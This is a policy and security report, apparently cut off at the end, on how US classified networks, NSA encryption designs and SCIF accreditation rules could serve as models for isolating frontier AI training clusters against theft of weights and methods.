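# Classified Networks and Air-Gapped Government Clouds as Models for Isolated AI Training

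## What classified isolation is and what a frontier training cluster needs

A classified network is a computer network that a government reserves for information whose disclosure would damage national security. The United States runs many, including SIPRNet, which carries Secret military traffic, and JWICS, which carries Top Secret intelligence. The nuclear weapons laboratories have their own supercomputers, and commercial cloud providers operate data centres only for customers with classified work. All of these systems are isolated from the public internet, some by having no physical connection to it and others by encrypting traffic that travels over shared lines.

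*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, argued that an AI developer would need a completely isolated network and protection equivalent to that for the most sensitive intelligence to hold off the strongest state attackers. It added that nobody could yet achieve this. The government has decades of practice at such isolation, but mostly with offices, databases and weapons codes, and isolating a cluster of a hundred thousand AI chips is a different task.

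### Levels, clearances and accreditation

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification according to the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies a document must be able to identify or describe that damage, and must choose the lower level when in significant doubt between two.

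Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence material that requires formal admission to a named compartment in addition to a clearance. It is a separate restriction rather than a fourth level above Top Secret, so a person with a Top Secret clearance cannot see it without being admitted to the compartment. The common label TS/SCI combines the classification level and the restriction.

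Nuclear weapons information has a separate system. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes that Congress sets some secrecy rules by statute, and the Atomic Energy Act is the main example. The act defines Restricted Data as, roughly, all information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production and use of the fissile material in them. Such information is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government removes it from the category. Under the executive order, by contrast, an official must decide to classify information, and may do so only if the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned it.

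Weights that a private company trains with its own money on its own machines do not obviously meet that condition. A laboratory could copy every practice of a classified facility and still hold no legally classified information, unless a government contract changed the information's legal status. It would then lack the protections that come with that status, such as government background investigations and the criminal law on mishandling secrets.

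A clearance is the government's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. Before that person can see a particular file, the order also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know, which means that their work requires the information. An engineer who maintains satellite software, for example, has no need-to-know for reports on submarines, whatever their clearance. When a threat is exceptional and the normal criteria for access seem too weak, a few senior officials may set up a special access program, which they must limit to a reasonably small number of people.

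Accreditation is the equivalent of clearance for facilities and systems. A responsible official formally decides that a facility or system may hold classified information, and is named on the decision. The best-known example is the SCIF, a room or building accredited to store and process SCI.

### What counts as an air gap

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks, so data crosses only on physical media or through a controlled one-way device. For example, an air-gapped computer might sit in a locked room with no cable or radio link to anything outside the room. To update its software, a technician writes the update to a disc, scans the disc on another machine and carries it in.

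Cryptographic separation isolates a network by encrypting the traffic it sends over lines shared with other users. Two military offices in different cities, for example, might each place an encryption device between their own computers and a commercial telephone company's fibre. The company can see that traffic is flowing and can cut the line, but it cannot read the traffic. A physical path still connects the outside world to the offices' equipment, so the protection depends on the encryption devices and their keys.

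An ordinary private network has neither property. A company's office network sits behind a firewall, a machine that applies rules about which connections to allow, and its staff read email and browse the web. One wrong rule or one infected laptop can let an outsider in.

Usage is looser than these definitions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary definition requires that there be no physical connection and that a person move any data by hand. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a post to a mailing list for certificate issuers and browser makers, quoted a proposal to add "or wirelessly", since a strict reader could otherwise call a machine with a working radio air-gapped. The requirement to move data by hand would also exclude a one-way device, because such a device runs automatically. In NIST's *logical perimeter* entry, the air gap is instead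 the point where a person with authority reviews output before it leaves. TechTarget's *air gapping* page counts machines that share a rack with connected ones, as well as "logical" air gaps, so a system that a vendor advertises as air-gapped may not be physically disconnected.

Even a strict air gap leaves many routes of attack open. RAND identified 38 routes, in nine categories, by which an attacker might reach a model's weights. Human intelligence, unauthorised physical access and supply chain attacks need no network connection to the target, and digital access to air-gapped networks is one of the 38. The heavily protected organisations that RAND lists as having suffered severe breaches include American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme.

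### Inside a frontier training cluster

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its task well (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The finished weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and anyone who copies them has the model.

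The training cluster is the machine that adjusts the weights. It is built around accelerators, chips that perform many similar calculations at once. The first long phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of them, according to Bengio and colleagues. No single chip can hold a frontier model, so software spreads the weights and the work over many chips, which exchange partial results throughout the run. They need a very fast internal network, since a slow link delays every chip that depends on it. This traffic between chips is the cluster's heaviest, and it can stay on site unless the developer spreads one run over several sites, which makes isolation easier.

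Storage holds the training data, logs and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through a run so that the run can resume after a failure. A long run produces many checkpoints, and each one is a complete copy of the weights that need protecting.

A recent accelerator draws about a kilowatt, so 100,000 of them, with their supporting processors, switches and cooling, need well over 100 megawatts. A site of that size has its own substations and cooling plant, and contractors who maintain them. Hardware fails constantly in a cluster this big, so technicians and the manufacturers' engineers go in and out to replace it. Researchers may never enter the building, but they start runs, read logs and change code every day.

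Making a model takes several steps, and they differ in how much contact with the outside they need.

| Step | What happens | Where the weights are | What must cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Staff gather and filter text, images and code | Nowhere yet | Bulk data inward |
| Pretraining | The cluster builds up general knowledge from the data | On the accelerators and in every checkpoint | Code, logs and spare parts |
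| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | Copies of the model attempt tasks, software or people score the results, and training adjusts the weights | On the training machines and on those that run the copies | Tasks, tools, test environments and human ratings |
| Serving | The finished model answers its users | On every serving machine | A constant stream of requests in and answers out |

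Pretraining looks like the easiest step to isolate once the data is inside. Serving is the hardest, and RAND named the need for constant online access as a limit on how far a commercial developer can isolate its models. Reinforcement learning falls in between because the model often runs code or uses tools that may need an outside connection.

Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains, which once came mostly from larger pretraining runs, now come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. This makes isolation harder, because a plan that isolated only pretraining would miss a growing share of the work. RAND's list of places where weights need protecting is broader still, covering training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, public access over the internet, and copies that run on a customer's premises.

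### What an attacker wants

The weights are the obvious target because someone who steals them avoids the cost of training, which RAND, citing published estimates, put at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would still need machines to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, but RAND judged that the machines would be cheap and that the architecture could be inferred from the weights.

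Algorithmic secrets are the methods that make training work better. They can be worth more than any one model because a good method carries over to the next. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to profit from a stolen method, so its value depends a lot on who steals it.

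Isolation protects model weights much better than training methods. Terabytes of weights are hard to move across a well-guarded boundary without anyone noticing, but a researcher may be able to explain a training method in one conversation, and an air gap does not stop people from sharing what they remember. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human sources as the most serious threat.

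The third aim is sabotage. An attacker might corrupt the data or code so that the model misbehaves later, or damage the cluster so that a training run fails. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a national AI security programme, lists malicious modification and sabotage alongside theft. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft and copying of weights, the 2026 one also concentrates on confidentiality, and neither offers a scale for sabotage. Classified practice is a little broader, since Executive Order 13526 requires agencies to protect the integrity of information on their systems as well as its secrecy.

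### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined its levels by the attacker that a system should withstand. It described five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and set a benchmark of defences for each class. Each benchmark includes all the defences from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation, up to | Some of the measures in the benchmark |
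|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | A cloud provider's data centre, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, logs of sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has far less money but real access | Interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
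| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output rate, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to TS/SCI, eight layers |

Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" their attackers, but RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations of the strongest kind. RAND's SL5 isolation also does not yet cover production use, where a model serves customers. For that, RAND recommended new hardware similar to the tamper-resistant modules that guard encryption keys.

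The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed some thirty people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and asked them how feasible each route of attack was for each class of attacker. It then placed each defence at the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the route. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens. SL5 is best read as an informed guess about what would be enough, and nobody has tested it against the attackers it is meant to stop.

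Others have nonetheless adopted the vocabulary. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn the top level into requirements for AI data centres. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, with 44 routes of attack instead of 38, and suggested that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. Federal policy has moved in the same general direction. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, commits the government to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, though the passage Lawfare reprinted specifies no security level.

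### Four questions for every case

A military network, a commercial cloud region and a weapons laboratory's supercomputer have little in common as machines, but we can compare them with each other and with a training cluster by asking four questions.

- What does it protect? It may be the secrecy of documents, of weights or of ideas in people's heads, or the correct working of a system. Good protection for one can be useless for another.
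- Against whom? RAND's five classes of attacker give a rough measure. A clean public record is weak evidence, because many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks known to them never became public.
- At what scale? The relevant quantities are cleared staff, chips, megawatts and the volume of data that crosses the boundary each day. An arrangement that works for a few hundred analysts may fail in a building where contractors replace parts around the clock.
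- Who vouches for it? On a government system an accrediting official does. A private AI developer has nobody in that role by default, and RAND described its own benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company can follow one to the letter without getting anyone's signature.

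## SIPRNet and JWICS: encrypted networks on shared lines

SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, carries information up to the Secret level for the Defense Department, the State Department and some other agencies. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries Top Secret and Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), mostly for the intelligence agencies. Both link sites around the world and run on the same protocols as the public internet, so their users have email, websites and shared files. These networks were designed to connect protected sites over lines that someone else may control, and an AI developer whose researchers and chips are in different cities would face the same problem.

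### Origins, users and modernization

Both networks grew out of the Defense Data Network, which the Pentagon created in the early 1980s when it split its operational traffic from the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. The Defense Data Network had separate segments for different levels of secrecy. SIPRNet replaced the Secret segment, and JWICS replaced the segments for Top Secret and SCI.

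The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's main IT office, runs SIPRNet, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) manages JWICS. MeriTalk, a trade news site, reports that JWICS began in the 1990s with video conferences between DIA headquarters and the Pentagon and now has hundreds of thousands of users. SIPRNet probably has more users, since press estimates after the 2010 WikiLeaks disclosures put the number of people with potential access at two or three million. Public counts of connected sites are scarce for both networks. An AI developer would have the advantage of needing to admit far fewer people, since authorized users caused most of the publicly known compromises of JWICS.

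Both networks had become outdated by the early 2020s. Demarest reported in *Pentagon's secret communications network to get upgrade from Booz Allen* (2022) that DISA called SIPRNet's framework "antiquated" and added the network to Thunderdome, a $6.8 million pilot that the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had begun that January. Thunderdome uses a "zero-trust" design, which checks every user and device at each request, including those already inside the network. Adding SIPRNet extended the pilot by six months, with completion due at the start of 2023.

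Katie Lipps, the JWICS programme chief, admitted that DIA had historically failed to keep up with replacing the network's equipment (Edwards, 2022, *DIA Awards JWICS Top Secret Network Modernization Contract*). In November 2022 DIA hired Invictus, a cybersecurity firm, to modernize the long-distance part of the network. The contract ran for one year with seven optional years, and its value was classified, according to Federal News Network. Agency officials called it the largest investment ever made in JWICS (Federal Times, 2022, *DIA awards contract to modernize secretive IT network to unnamed firm*). By October 2024 DIA's chief information officer, Doug Cossa, said that the hardware replacement was almost done and that he expected later updates to include AI assistance (Breaking Defense, *DIA 'almost done' with JWICS tech refresh goal to enhance network resiliency*).

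Old equipment is a security problem because manufacturers eventually stop fixing its flaws. An AI developer replaces its chips every few years for commercial reasons, but it might still neglect the switches and encryption devices around them.

### The path of one packet

Suppose an analyst at a base in Virginia emails a colleague at a base in Germany. Software splits the email into packets, small blocks of data that each carry the addresses of the sending and receiving computers.

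1. A packet leaves the analyst's computer unencrypted and crosses the building's local network. Engineers call this the red side. Anyone who taps a cable or controls a machine here can read the packet, so the entire red side has to be in space that the government has accredited for the material.
2. At the edge of the site the packet reaches a Type 1 encryptor, a device that the National Security Agency (NSA) has certified to protect classified traffic. A typical model encrypts the whole packet, including the addresses of the two computers, and wraps the result in a new packet addressed to the encryptor in Germany.
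3. The wrapped packet goes out on the black side, where everything is encrypted. Routers forward it like any other traffic, over lines that the Pentagon owns or leases.
4. The encryptor in Germany checks whether anyone has altered the packet and discards it if so. Otherwise it decrypts the packet and passes the original to the red network there, which delivers it.

Real routes can be longer, since traffic may pass through protected government sites that decrypt it and encrypt it again.

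Someone watching the line in step 3 cannot read the email or see which two people are corresponding. They can see when the two encryptors communicate and roughly how much data they exchange, though some encryptors hide the volume by sending filler when there is nothing to send. The observer can also record the encrypted traffic and try to decrypt it years later. This matters less for model weights, which lose much of their value as better models appear, than for the name of a spy who may be working for decades.

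The timing of traffic bursts between two of an AI developer's sites might reveal when a training run starts, stops or saves a checkpoint. This is much less serious than a leak of the weights, but a rival government might care about it.

### Keys and cables

Encryption makes it possible to secure a long line by protecting its keys, the secret numbers that devices use to scramble and unscramble data. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions* describes two ways to supply keys to the company's fastest series of TACLANE devices, which are among the most widely used. The devices can get keys through the Key Management Infrastructure, the system that the NSA uses to issue and track them. Staff can also load the same key into the devices in advance, so that they can communicate when they cannot reach the NSA's system. Staff must guard preloaded keys carefully,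 because one lost key can expose every device that shares it.

The government controls who may hold Type 1 equipment, and a private developer would need a sponsor and trained custodians. The NSA would therefore become part of the developer's security arrangements, and the developer would have to trust the agency's keys.

Sometimes it is easier to protect the cable than to encrypt the traffic. A protected distribution system is a cable run with enough physical safeguards, such as sealed metal conduit, alarms and regular inspections, to carry unencrypted classified data through a less secure area. A base might use one to connect two secure buildings a few hundred metres apart. An AI campus could protect the fibre between neighbouring data halls in the same way, since that fibre may carry too much traffic to encrypt cheaply. This would not work between cities, because nobody can inspect a thousand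 kilometres of conduit often enough.

### The Rule of Two

The NSA also runs a programme called Commercial Solutions for Classified, under which agencies protect classified traffic with ordinary commercial products. They use two layers of encryption from different makers instead of one specially certified device. *CSfC Program*, a web page by Sigma Defense, which builds such systems, calls this the Rule of Two.

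The agency publishes a design for each use. The current version of its Multi-Site Connectivity design, dated March 2026 and described in NSA's *Capability Packages*, connects networks of the same security level through two nested, independent encryption tunnels. An inner device encrypts each packet, and an outer device encrypts the result. Data on the gray network between the two devices has one layer of encryption. CommScope, a maker of network equipment, explains that the gray network must stay under the physical control of the owner or a trusted third party. The doubly encrypted traffic can cross almost any network. An NSA briefing by Dunker and Green, *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC)*, shows it crossing the public internet.

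The second layer protects against a flaw in the first. If each product had a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 10,000. These figures are only an illustration, and independence is doubtful because two brands may share a software library or a chip, and one careless or dishonest administrator may manage both. Dunker and Green therefore require the inner and outer components to be diverse.

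The March 2026 documents also address the risk that quantum computers might one day break common methods of agreeing on keys. They add newer algorithms as "objective" requirements, which customers should aim for but need not yet meet. A separate annex covers secret keys that both ends hold in advance, which would resist a quantum attack.

This looks like the more accessible model for a private developer, because anyone can read the designs and buy most of the products. But copying a design does not bring NSA approval. The risk assessment for each design is classified, and the agency distributes it to government customers on JWICS and SIPRNet. A private company could therefore build the same system without learning which weaknesses the NSA had found and accepted.

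### How fast encryptors run

Encryptor speed used to be a serious limit. General Dynamics (2017) announced TS/SCI certification for the TACLANE-FLEX, which handles between 100 megabits and one gigabit per second, enough for an office. Viasat's KG-142, also NSA-certified up to TS/SCI, reaches 200 gigabits per second, according to Defense Advancement's trade directory entry *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor*.

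In 2022 the NSA hired General Dynamics to develop a much faster encryptor. General Dynamics' *GD Mission Systems Receives NSA Contract for High Assurance Ethernet Encryptor* (2022) put its total speed at 1.6 terabits per second, over eight times that of any other certified encryptor at the time. That total combines both directions, each running at up to 800 gigabits per second. The company's *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions (100Gb-1.6Tb)* gives the same rating for a unit that occupies a single slot in an equipment rack. The contract was for a "certifiable" device, and the maker's speed rating does not show that the NSA has certified the module that reaches that speed.

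The table shows how long each device would take to send a 5-terabyte checkpoint in one direction at its full rated speed.

| Device | Published rating | Time for 5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| TACLANE-FLEX | Up to 1 Gb/s | About 11 hours |
| KG-142 | Up to 200 Gb/s | About 7 minutes, if the rating adds both directions |
| TACLANE E-Series with two of its fastest modules | 800 Gb/s each way | 50 seconds |

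Encryption therefore does not prevent sites from copying finished weights to each other, but it remains an obstacle inside a cluster, where recent accelerators often each have network connections of 400 to 800 gigabits per second. The fastest encryption unit could serve only one or two accelerators, and a cluster may have 100,000. The traffic needed for a training run spread over several sites depends on how its designers divide the work.

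These speeds also help an attacker. A thief who took over a machine on the red side could use a link that moves a checkpoint in 50 seconds to steal one just as quickly. The encryptor would encrypt the stolen copy and send it to the other site.

### Permission to connect

To join SIPRNet, a site must follow the procedure in DISA's *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide* (March 2023), as well as buy an encryptor and order a line. The guide covers the Pentagon's shared network and the services that run on it.

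Only a component of the Defense Department can request a connection, so a contractor needs a component to sponsor it. The Defense Security Service's *NISP SIPRNet Circuit Approval Process* (2016) describes how cleared companies can get a connection if their contracts require one. An AI developer with no such contract could not connect, however good its security.

The applicant then has its own network assessed, and an authorizing official signs a document permitting the network to operate, sometimes with conditions. For a contractor's classified network, that official comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. Intelligence agencies authorize their own networks under a separate directive. The applicant submits the signed document to DISA with a network diagram, an agreement with an approved security monitoring provider, and its consent to monitoring. It must also register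 the types of traffic it will send.

DISA typically reviews a complete application within five business days. Approval usually lasts up to three years, or under 90 days for a network authorized only for testing. Two Pentagon risk committees also review new requests from civilian federal agencies to join SIPRNet. A network's owner may have to repeat the assessment early after a significant change to the network.

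DISA enforces the deadlines. Each week it sends a list of connections whose approvals have lapsed to the military headquarters that defends the Pentagon's networks, which can order DISA to disconnect them. The customer keeps paying for the line while it is cut off. Clouds authorized to hold Secret data, known as Impact Level 6, must go through the same approval as any other SIPRNet site, according to a Pentagon rule reprinted on the website STIG Viewer, *For Impact Level 6, the Mission Owner must process connection approval* (2025).

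The strictness makes sense because the sites share one network. An unapproved system can create a vulnerability for every system connected to SIPRNet, according to a requirement that STIG Viewer (2022) reprints. An AI developer linking several offices to a cluster would have the same exposure, and its security would depend most on its least careful office. The developer could copy the expiry dates and the power to disconnect fairly easily, but it would have more trouble finding somebody outside the chain of command who would disconnect a research team in the middle of a project.

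### Gateways to other networks

People on classified networks still need weather data, software updates and messages from less secret systems. A cross-domain solution is a gateway that inspects and passes selected data between networks of different classification. For example, a gateway might accept a weather file from an unclassified network, check that it matches the expected format, scan it for malicious code, and release a clean copy onto SIPRNet. Data going the other way gets stricter checks, often including human review, because it could contain secrets.

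DISA describes gateways for file transfer, web services and email, some automatic and others manual. Each needs its own authorization under a separate Pentagon policy, apart from the usual network assessment. DISA also describes connection zones between SIPRNet and other federal agencies. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have some access to SIPRNet, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve any request to connect an allied network.

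Gateways work best on small messages with rigid formats, such as a numerical report with twelve known fields, because these are easier to check than a large compressed file that could contain almost anything. A training cluster could therefore accept bulk training data through a one-way device and release only short logs in a fixed format. A gateway that had to release arbitrary files would offer much weaker protection, because a filter cannot easily tell a slice of model weights from other dense numerical data.

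### Are these networks air-gapped?

News reports often describe SIPRNet and JWICS as air-gapped. One example is IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, a story about a disputed incident on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network.

DISA's own account contradicts the claim that SIPRNet and JWICS are air-gapped in the strict sense. The Pentagon's shared network consists of owned and leased systems, and DISA lists NIPRNet, SIPRNet and JWICS together as data services on it. NIPRNet exchanges traffic with the public internet through controlled access points. Encryption keeps the classified services' traffic separate, and gateways connect them to other networks by design. "Cryptographic separation with controlled gateways" is therefore a more accurate description than "air gap".

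There is some basis for loosely calling these networks air-gapped, since someone at a SIPRNet terminal cannot open an ordinary website and an outsider cannot send packets directly to that terminal. But a developer who copied these networks believing they were air-gapped would underestimate how much their isolation depends on encryptors, keys and gateways. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for a completely isolated network. Taken literally, that would rule out a cluster linked to distant offices the way SIPRNet is.

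Physical separation can also fail. In 2008, malware on a thumb drive reached classified military computers, and the Pentagon temporarily banned such drives. Air-gapped sites depend on the same kind of removable media for their data.

### Three designs compared

An AI developer could copy SIPRNet's design, put everything at one isolated site, or run several isolated sites and carry data between them on drives.

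| Design | Linking AI offices to a cluster | Linking clusters to each other | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic separation | Good: researchers can work from another city, if their offices are as secure as the cluster | Good for copying weights; expensive for a shared training run | A compromised machine at one site can reach the others |
| One-site physical isolation | Good only if the researchers move to the site | Possible only between neighbouring buildings, over protected cable | Staff must live nearby, and one site limits power and space |
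| Multi-site isolation with data on media | Poor: every log and code change waits for a courier | Adequate for finished weights and datasets; useless for a shared run | Each drive may hold a complete copy of the weights, and drives can carry malware in |

A courier who delivers a petabyte of drives after a day's journey moves an average of about 93 gigabits per second, close to what a KG-142 handles in one direction. But the delay is a problem, because a shared training run cannot pause for a day at every exchange between chips, and a researcher who finds an error in a log wants to fix it that afternoon.

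For offices, cryptographic separation seems the most workable choice if the developer limits the link's bandwidth. Researchers mostly need to read logs and send code, both of which are small. A hardware limit of 10 megabits per second on data leaving the cluster would allow this, but copying out a 5-terabyte checkpoint would take about 46 days. The limiter should be at the cluster's end, so that someone who controls an office machine cannot change it.

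Training clusters are harder to link securely, because a connection fast enough for joint training would also let someone steal the model in minutes. Training at one large site avoids this risk, as long as the site can get enough power. Developers that outgrow a single site would need encrypted links between their clusters, and the SL5 Standard adapts the practice of using two encryptors to AI sites.

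## How a SCIF data centre is built and accredited

An encrypted link protects data only between buildings, so the buildings at each end need their own protection. SCI has to be handled inside a SCIF, which is usually an office or a conference room. On 30 July 2026 two American companies announced a plan to run AI training hardware inside SCIFs. Their data centres would have to follow rules written mostly for offices.

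### The CoreWeave and Leidos plan

CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to leading developers, plans to offer its cloud platform to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies inside "SCIF-accredited data centers" (CoreWeave, 2026). It would supply the machines, networking, storage and software for training and running models. Leidos, a large defence contractor, would design the security architecture, support accreditation, run cyber operations and deliver the service to government customers. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, describes Leidos's share as the work a commercial cloud provider cannot do itself.

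The companies announced plans but did not report delivering anything. They named no site or opening date, did not say who owns the data centres, and said the amount of computing would depend on mission requirements and federal funding. According to Barchart's investor article *The Biggest Concern Hanging Over CoreWeave Stock Has Finally Eased*, they also gave no price and still needed to sign final agreements.

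Any such service needs two approvals. One covers the facility's walls, doors, alarms and cables, and the other covers the computer system inside. Both are necessary because either part can be insecure even when the other is secure.

### Walls and storage

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive ICD 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), requires staff to process, store, use and discuss SCI only in an accredited SCIF. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the construction details.

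A SCIF's perimeter is a continuous shell of walls, floor, ceiling, doors and windows, including every point where a pipe or duct passes through. The standard wall has three layers of gypsum board on studs, with sound-deadening fill between the studs. It must run from the true floor to the true ceiling. In a data hall, cables and cooling air often run under a raised floor, so a wall that stopped at the visible floor would leave a gap big enough to crawl through.

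How strongly a SCIF must be built depends on how classified material is stored when staff leave. In closed storage, staff lock all of it in approved safes, while in open storage it stays out. A data centre would probably count as open storage, since its thousands of running servers can't be locked in safes every night.

| Storage inside the United States | Suggested wall | Guards must respond to an alarm within |
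|---|---|---|
| Closed | Standard | 15 minutes |
| Open, with security in depth | Standard | 15 minutes |
| Open, without security in depth | Reinforced with steel mesh or plywood | 5 minutes |

Security in depth means at least one extra layer of protection that is likely to reveal an intruder before they reach the SCIF. A fenced compound with a controlled gate can qualify, as can a military base with its own guards. Many data centre campuses already have a fence and a gate, so they could plausibly use the standard wall and the longer response time if the government's accrediting official agrees.

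The standard wall also muffles speech. Few people hold classified conversations beside noisy server racks, and the specifications exempt perimeter doors from the acoustic rules if an area is not meant for discussion. A sensible design would therefore keep meetings in a separate soundproof room and ban classified conversation in the data hall.

### Pipes, ducts and cables

A data centre needs far more openings in its shell than an office because it takes in a lot of power and gives off the same amount of heat. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center asks designers to keep openings to a minimum. Vent and duct openings larger than 96 square inches, about 25 centimetres on a side, need fixed steel bars or grilles unless they are less than six inches wide in one direction. Builders must also leave a hatch through which inspectors can check the bars. Bars in a large duct slow the air,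 so the cooling engineers need to know about them early.

Metal pipes and conduits can carry stray electrical signals out of the building. The usual remedies are to ground the metal or insert a short section that does not conduct electricity.

Two of the rules are poorly suited to data centres. Electrical supplies "should" enter at a single point, but data centre operators usually bring in power by two or more routes so that one failure does not stop the machines. Utilities that serve other areas may not cross a SCIF without the accrediting official's approval, so a cloud company that converted one hall of a commercial building might have to reroute cooling pipes that its ordinary customers depend on.

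For some requirements, the official can accept a mitigation, a non-standard method that protects at least as well as the standard one. The official cannot accept mitigations for equipment such as combination locks, for which the government relies on tested models.

### Alarms, doors and visitors

An intrusion detection system must protect a SCIF whenever nobody is inside. Motion sensors cover the areas where someone could reasonably get in, and each perimeter door has both a motion sensor and a high-security switch. The control unit sits inside the SCIF, and any alarm line that leaves the building must be encrypted. The system may not reset itself after an alarm, because someone with SCI access must first inspect the space and find the cause. More than one false alarm in 30 days triggers a technical review.

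If the alarm system fails, people with SCI access must occupy the SCIF until it works again, or guards must watch the whole outside perimeter. Either is easy for a conference room but expensive for a warehouse-sized building. A training cluster would probably have staff present around the clock, so the alarm would be a backup in the main hall and matter more in plant rooms that people rarely visit.

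Each SCIF has one primary door, with a government-approved deadbolt, a combination lock and an access control device such as a badge reader. Emergency exits cannot be opened from outside and are alarmed at all times. Perimeter doors close automatically, and the specifications recommend a vestibule so that nobody can see in when a door opens.

Under the specifications, staff may let someone who lacks the right access into a room that holds the most tightly controlled compartments only after putting all the relevant material away, out of sight. A fully briefed person must then watch the visitor constantly. In an office, staff can put the material away by clearing the desks, but in a data hall it is on the machines that the visiting technician has come to repair.

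### TEMPEST

TEMPEST is the government's name for electromagnetic leakage and the measures against it. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and causes small changes in the current on its power lines, and these can carry traces of the data the equipment is processing. The main defences are distance, metal shielding and filters on cables.

A government specialist called a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority reviews the plans for each SCIF and recommends measures against eavesdropping. Under the 2021 specifications, builders install radio shielding when this specialist directs it. The decision depends partly on how much the equipment's signals fade before they reach the edge of the inspectable space. The inspectable space is roughly the area around the equipment where an eavesdropper could not practically operate, or where the authorities could find and remove them. A data hall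 in the middle of a large fenced campus may therefore need less shielding than an office that shares a wall with an unrelated tenant.

The rules may soon be less flexible. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, Holland & Knight lawyers Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) described a 2025 revision of the SCIF standards as the largest in 15 years. The revision called for shielding built into walls, ceilings and doors, with conductive enclosures, shielded cabling and power filters. They warned that many, perhaps most, existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild. Contractors had until the end of 2025 to write compliance plans and four to five years to carry them out.

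In May 2026 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for these plans, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026). The property firm reports that the 2021 specifications, version 1.5.1, still govern, but that a revised version is coming and will apply to existing SCIFs too. This conflicts with the lawyers' account, in which the new standard already applied. The property firm's account is later and so probably more current, although the firm has a commercial interest in telling contractors not to wait. Anyone who starts building a SCIF data centre now may have to meet stricter shielding rules soon after it opens, and shielding costs much less to include during construction than to add later.

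### Who accredits a SCIF, and who can close it

The head of an intelligence agency can accredit SCIFs or delegate that power to a single named Accrediting Official. A company cannot accredit its own building, so CoreWeave and Leidos would need an agency to sponsor each site. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adapts ICD 705 for private AI data centres and gives the accrediting role to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, which is a much weaker check than accreditation by an agency.

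Accreditation starts before construction, when the accrediting official approves the design concept, the final design and a construction security plan, which sets out who may enter the site and how guards search them. A site security manager inspects the work and must report any violation within three business days. Builders should be American companies employing US citizens, though permanent residents are also allowed. The official must approve precautions for anyone else. These rules are manageable for an office built by a crew of twenty, but a large data centre may have thousands of construction workers, who would all have to pass through the same controls.

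The official can also withdraw accreditation, and ICD 705 leaves the detailed criteria to a separate standard. Stolley and colleagues warn that a contractor that fails to make required upgrades risks losing its accreditation. A data centre that lost accreditation could no longer lawfully process SCI. It could be re-accredited if it had stayed under Secret-level control for less than a year.

An agency can waive a requirement or impose a stricter one if it documents a mission need. ICD 705 gives that decision to the agency head or one senior delegate, who cannot be the Accrediting Official. This prevents an Accrediting Official who is under pressure to open a facility from waiving the requirements it fails to meet.

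### Published build times

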